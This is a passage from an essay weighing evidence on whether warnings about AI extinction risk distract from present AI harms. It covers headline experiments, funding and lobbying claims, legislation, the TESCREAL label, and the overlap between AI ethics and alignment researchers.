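Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about AI's present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep differences in style from affecting the results. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how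 large their impact would be.

Reading headlines about extinction led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. It did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms. Participants thought present harms were more likely than extinction, even after reading the headlines.

In the May experiment, however, the extinction headlines lowered participants' ratings of the impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After adjustment, this effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and it did not appear in the larger June experiment.

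The experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, in which people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. But they measured reactions to five headlines in one sitting, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also rate both dangers highly, whereas a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them.

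Other evidence suggests that extinction warnings had little effect on the public at first. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign groups, argue that the warnings had not produced sustained public action, and that people become more concerned when they hear about threats to jobs, relationships and mental health. Coxon's post then reached an enormous audience, but present harms may have helped it do so. Public opinion had turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and in a later Reuters/Ipsos survey 77% of respondents worried about rising electricity rates. Lichtenberg thinks this made people more willing to listen to Coxon. If he is right, anger about a present harm increased attention to extinction, and the two concerns were not competing.

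### Money and law

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) apply the criticism to institutions. They write for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on how automated systems affect people's rights. They say they take long-term risks seriously, but they object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a practically endless number of future generations, because the result outweighs any harm to people alive now, including violations of their human rights. A funder who reasons this way will always prioritize preventing extinction.

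Their evidence on funding is that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, had directed $336 million to AI safety research. They take the figure from a 2023 post on LessWrong, the rationalists' forum. Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show that the money would otherwise have gone to work on bias or surveillance. Open Philanthropy also funds charities that mainly help people alive today, as Asterisk notes, so the money might instead have gone to causes unrelated to AI.

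Loi and colleagues' evidence on law is that Open Philanthropy's fellowship programme placed a fellow in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the funder had access to an important office. To show that the access distracted senators from present harms, Loi and colleagues would need an example of a rule on those harms that Heinrich or his colleagues dropped as a result, and they don't give one.

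Swoboda and colleagues give examples of politicians acting on present harms despite the extinction warnings. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be some trade-offs between addressing present harms and addressing extinction risk, and that the British government's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasised extinction.

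Extinction warnings can affect legislation, however. Gold (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that Coxon's warning jolted some lawmakers while senators were preparing an AI safety bill. Congress has limited time, so work on that bill could take time away from other bills, but so far nobody has shown that it did. Even Anthropic's draft would leave state laws on child safety in place.

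AlgorithmWatch's point about calculation applies only to people who rely on future generations to make extinction matter. Hubinger doesn't need to, because a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths among people already alive. The group also objects that such probabilities are personal judgements that nobody can check against a record of past cases, which is more relevant to him. So the underlying disagreement is about how likely the catastrophe is. Ozy Brennan makes the same point in Asterisk, arguing that the dispute between Torres and the longtermists rests on factual questions about the danger of AI.

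### One label for many people

Brennan mainly criticizes "TESCREAL", an acronym that Torres and Timnit Gebru coined for seven overlapping beliefs: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Brennan grants that the label describes something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delay will cause deaths, but both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who disagree about most things but both take liberal democracy for granted.

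Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting to enhance human beings or settle space. The same label covers both Yudkowsky and Andreessen, although an investor in AI companies gains if governments listen to Andreessen and stands to lose a great deal if they listen to Yudkowsky. We therefore can't use the label to determine whose interests a warning serves.

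Bristow and colleagues make a related case about the supposed camps of AI ethics and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend). Researchers in both camps tend to think that technology companies don't take responsibility seriously, and they support many of the same policies. They disagree most about how likely AI is to escape human control. They also differ in values, since alignment researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future people, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already badly off.

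Bristow and colleagues do not ask ethics researchers to drop the complaint about corporate interests. Some of those researchers want their opponents to acknowledge that extinction talk benefits technology companies, whether or not the danger is real. Safety advocates who fought Anthropic's draft bill should find this modest request easy to accept. Both camps also blame competition between companies for much of the harm. Coxon told Axios that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners", and critics of biased or unreliable products have long made the same complaint.
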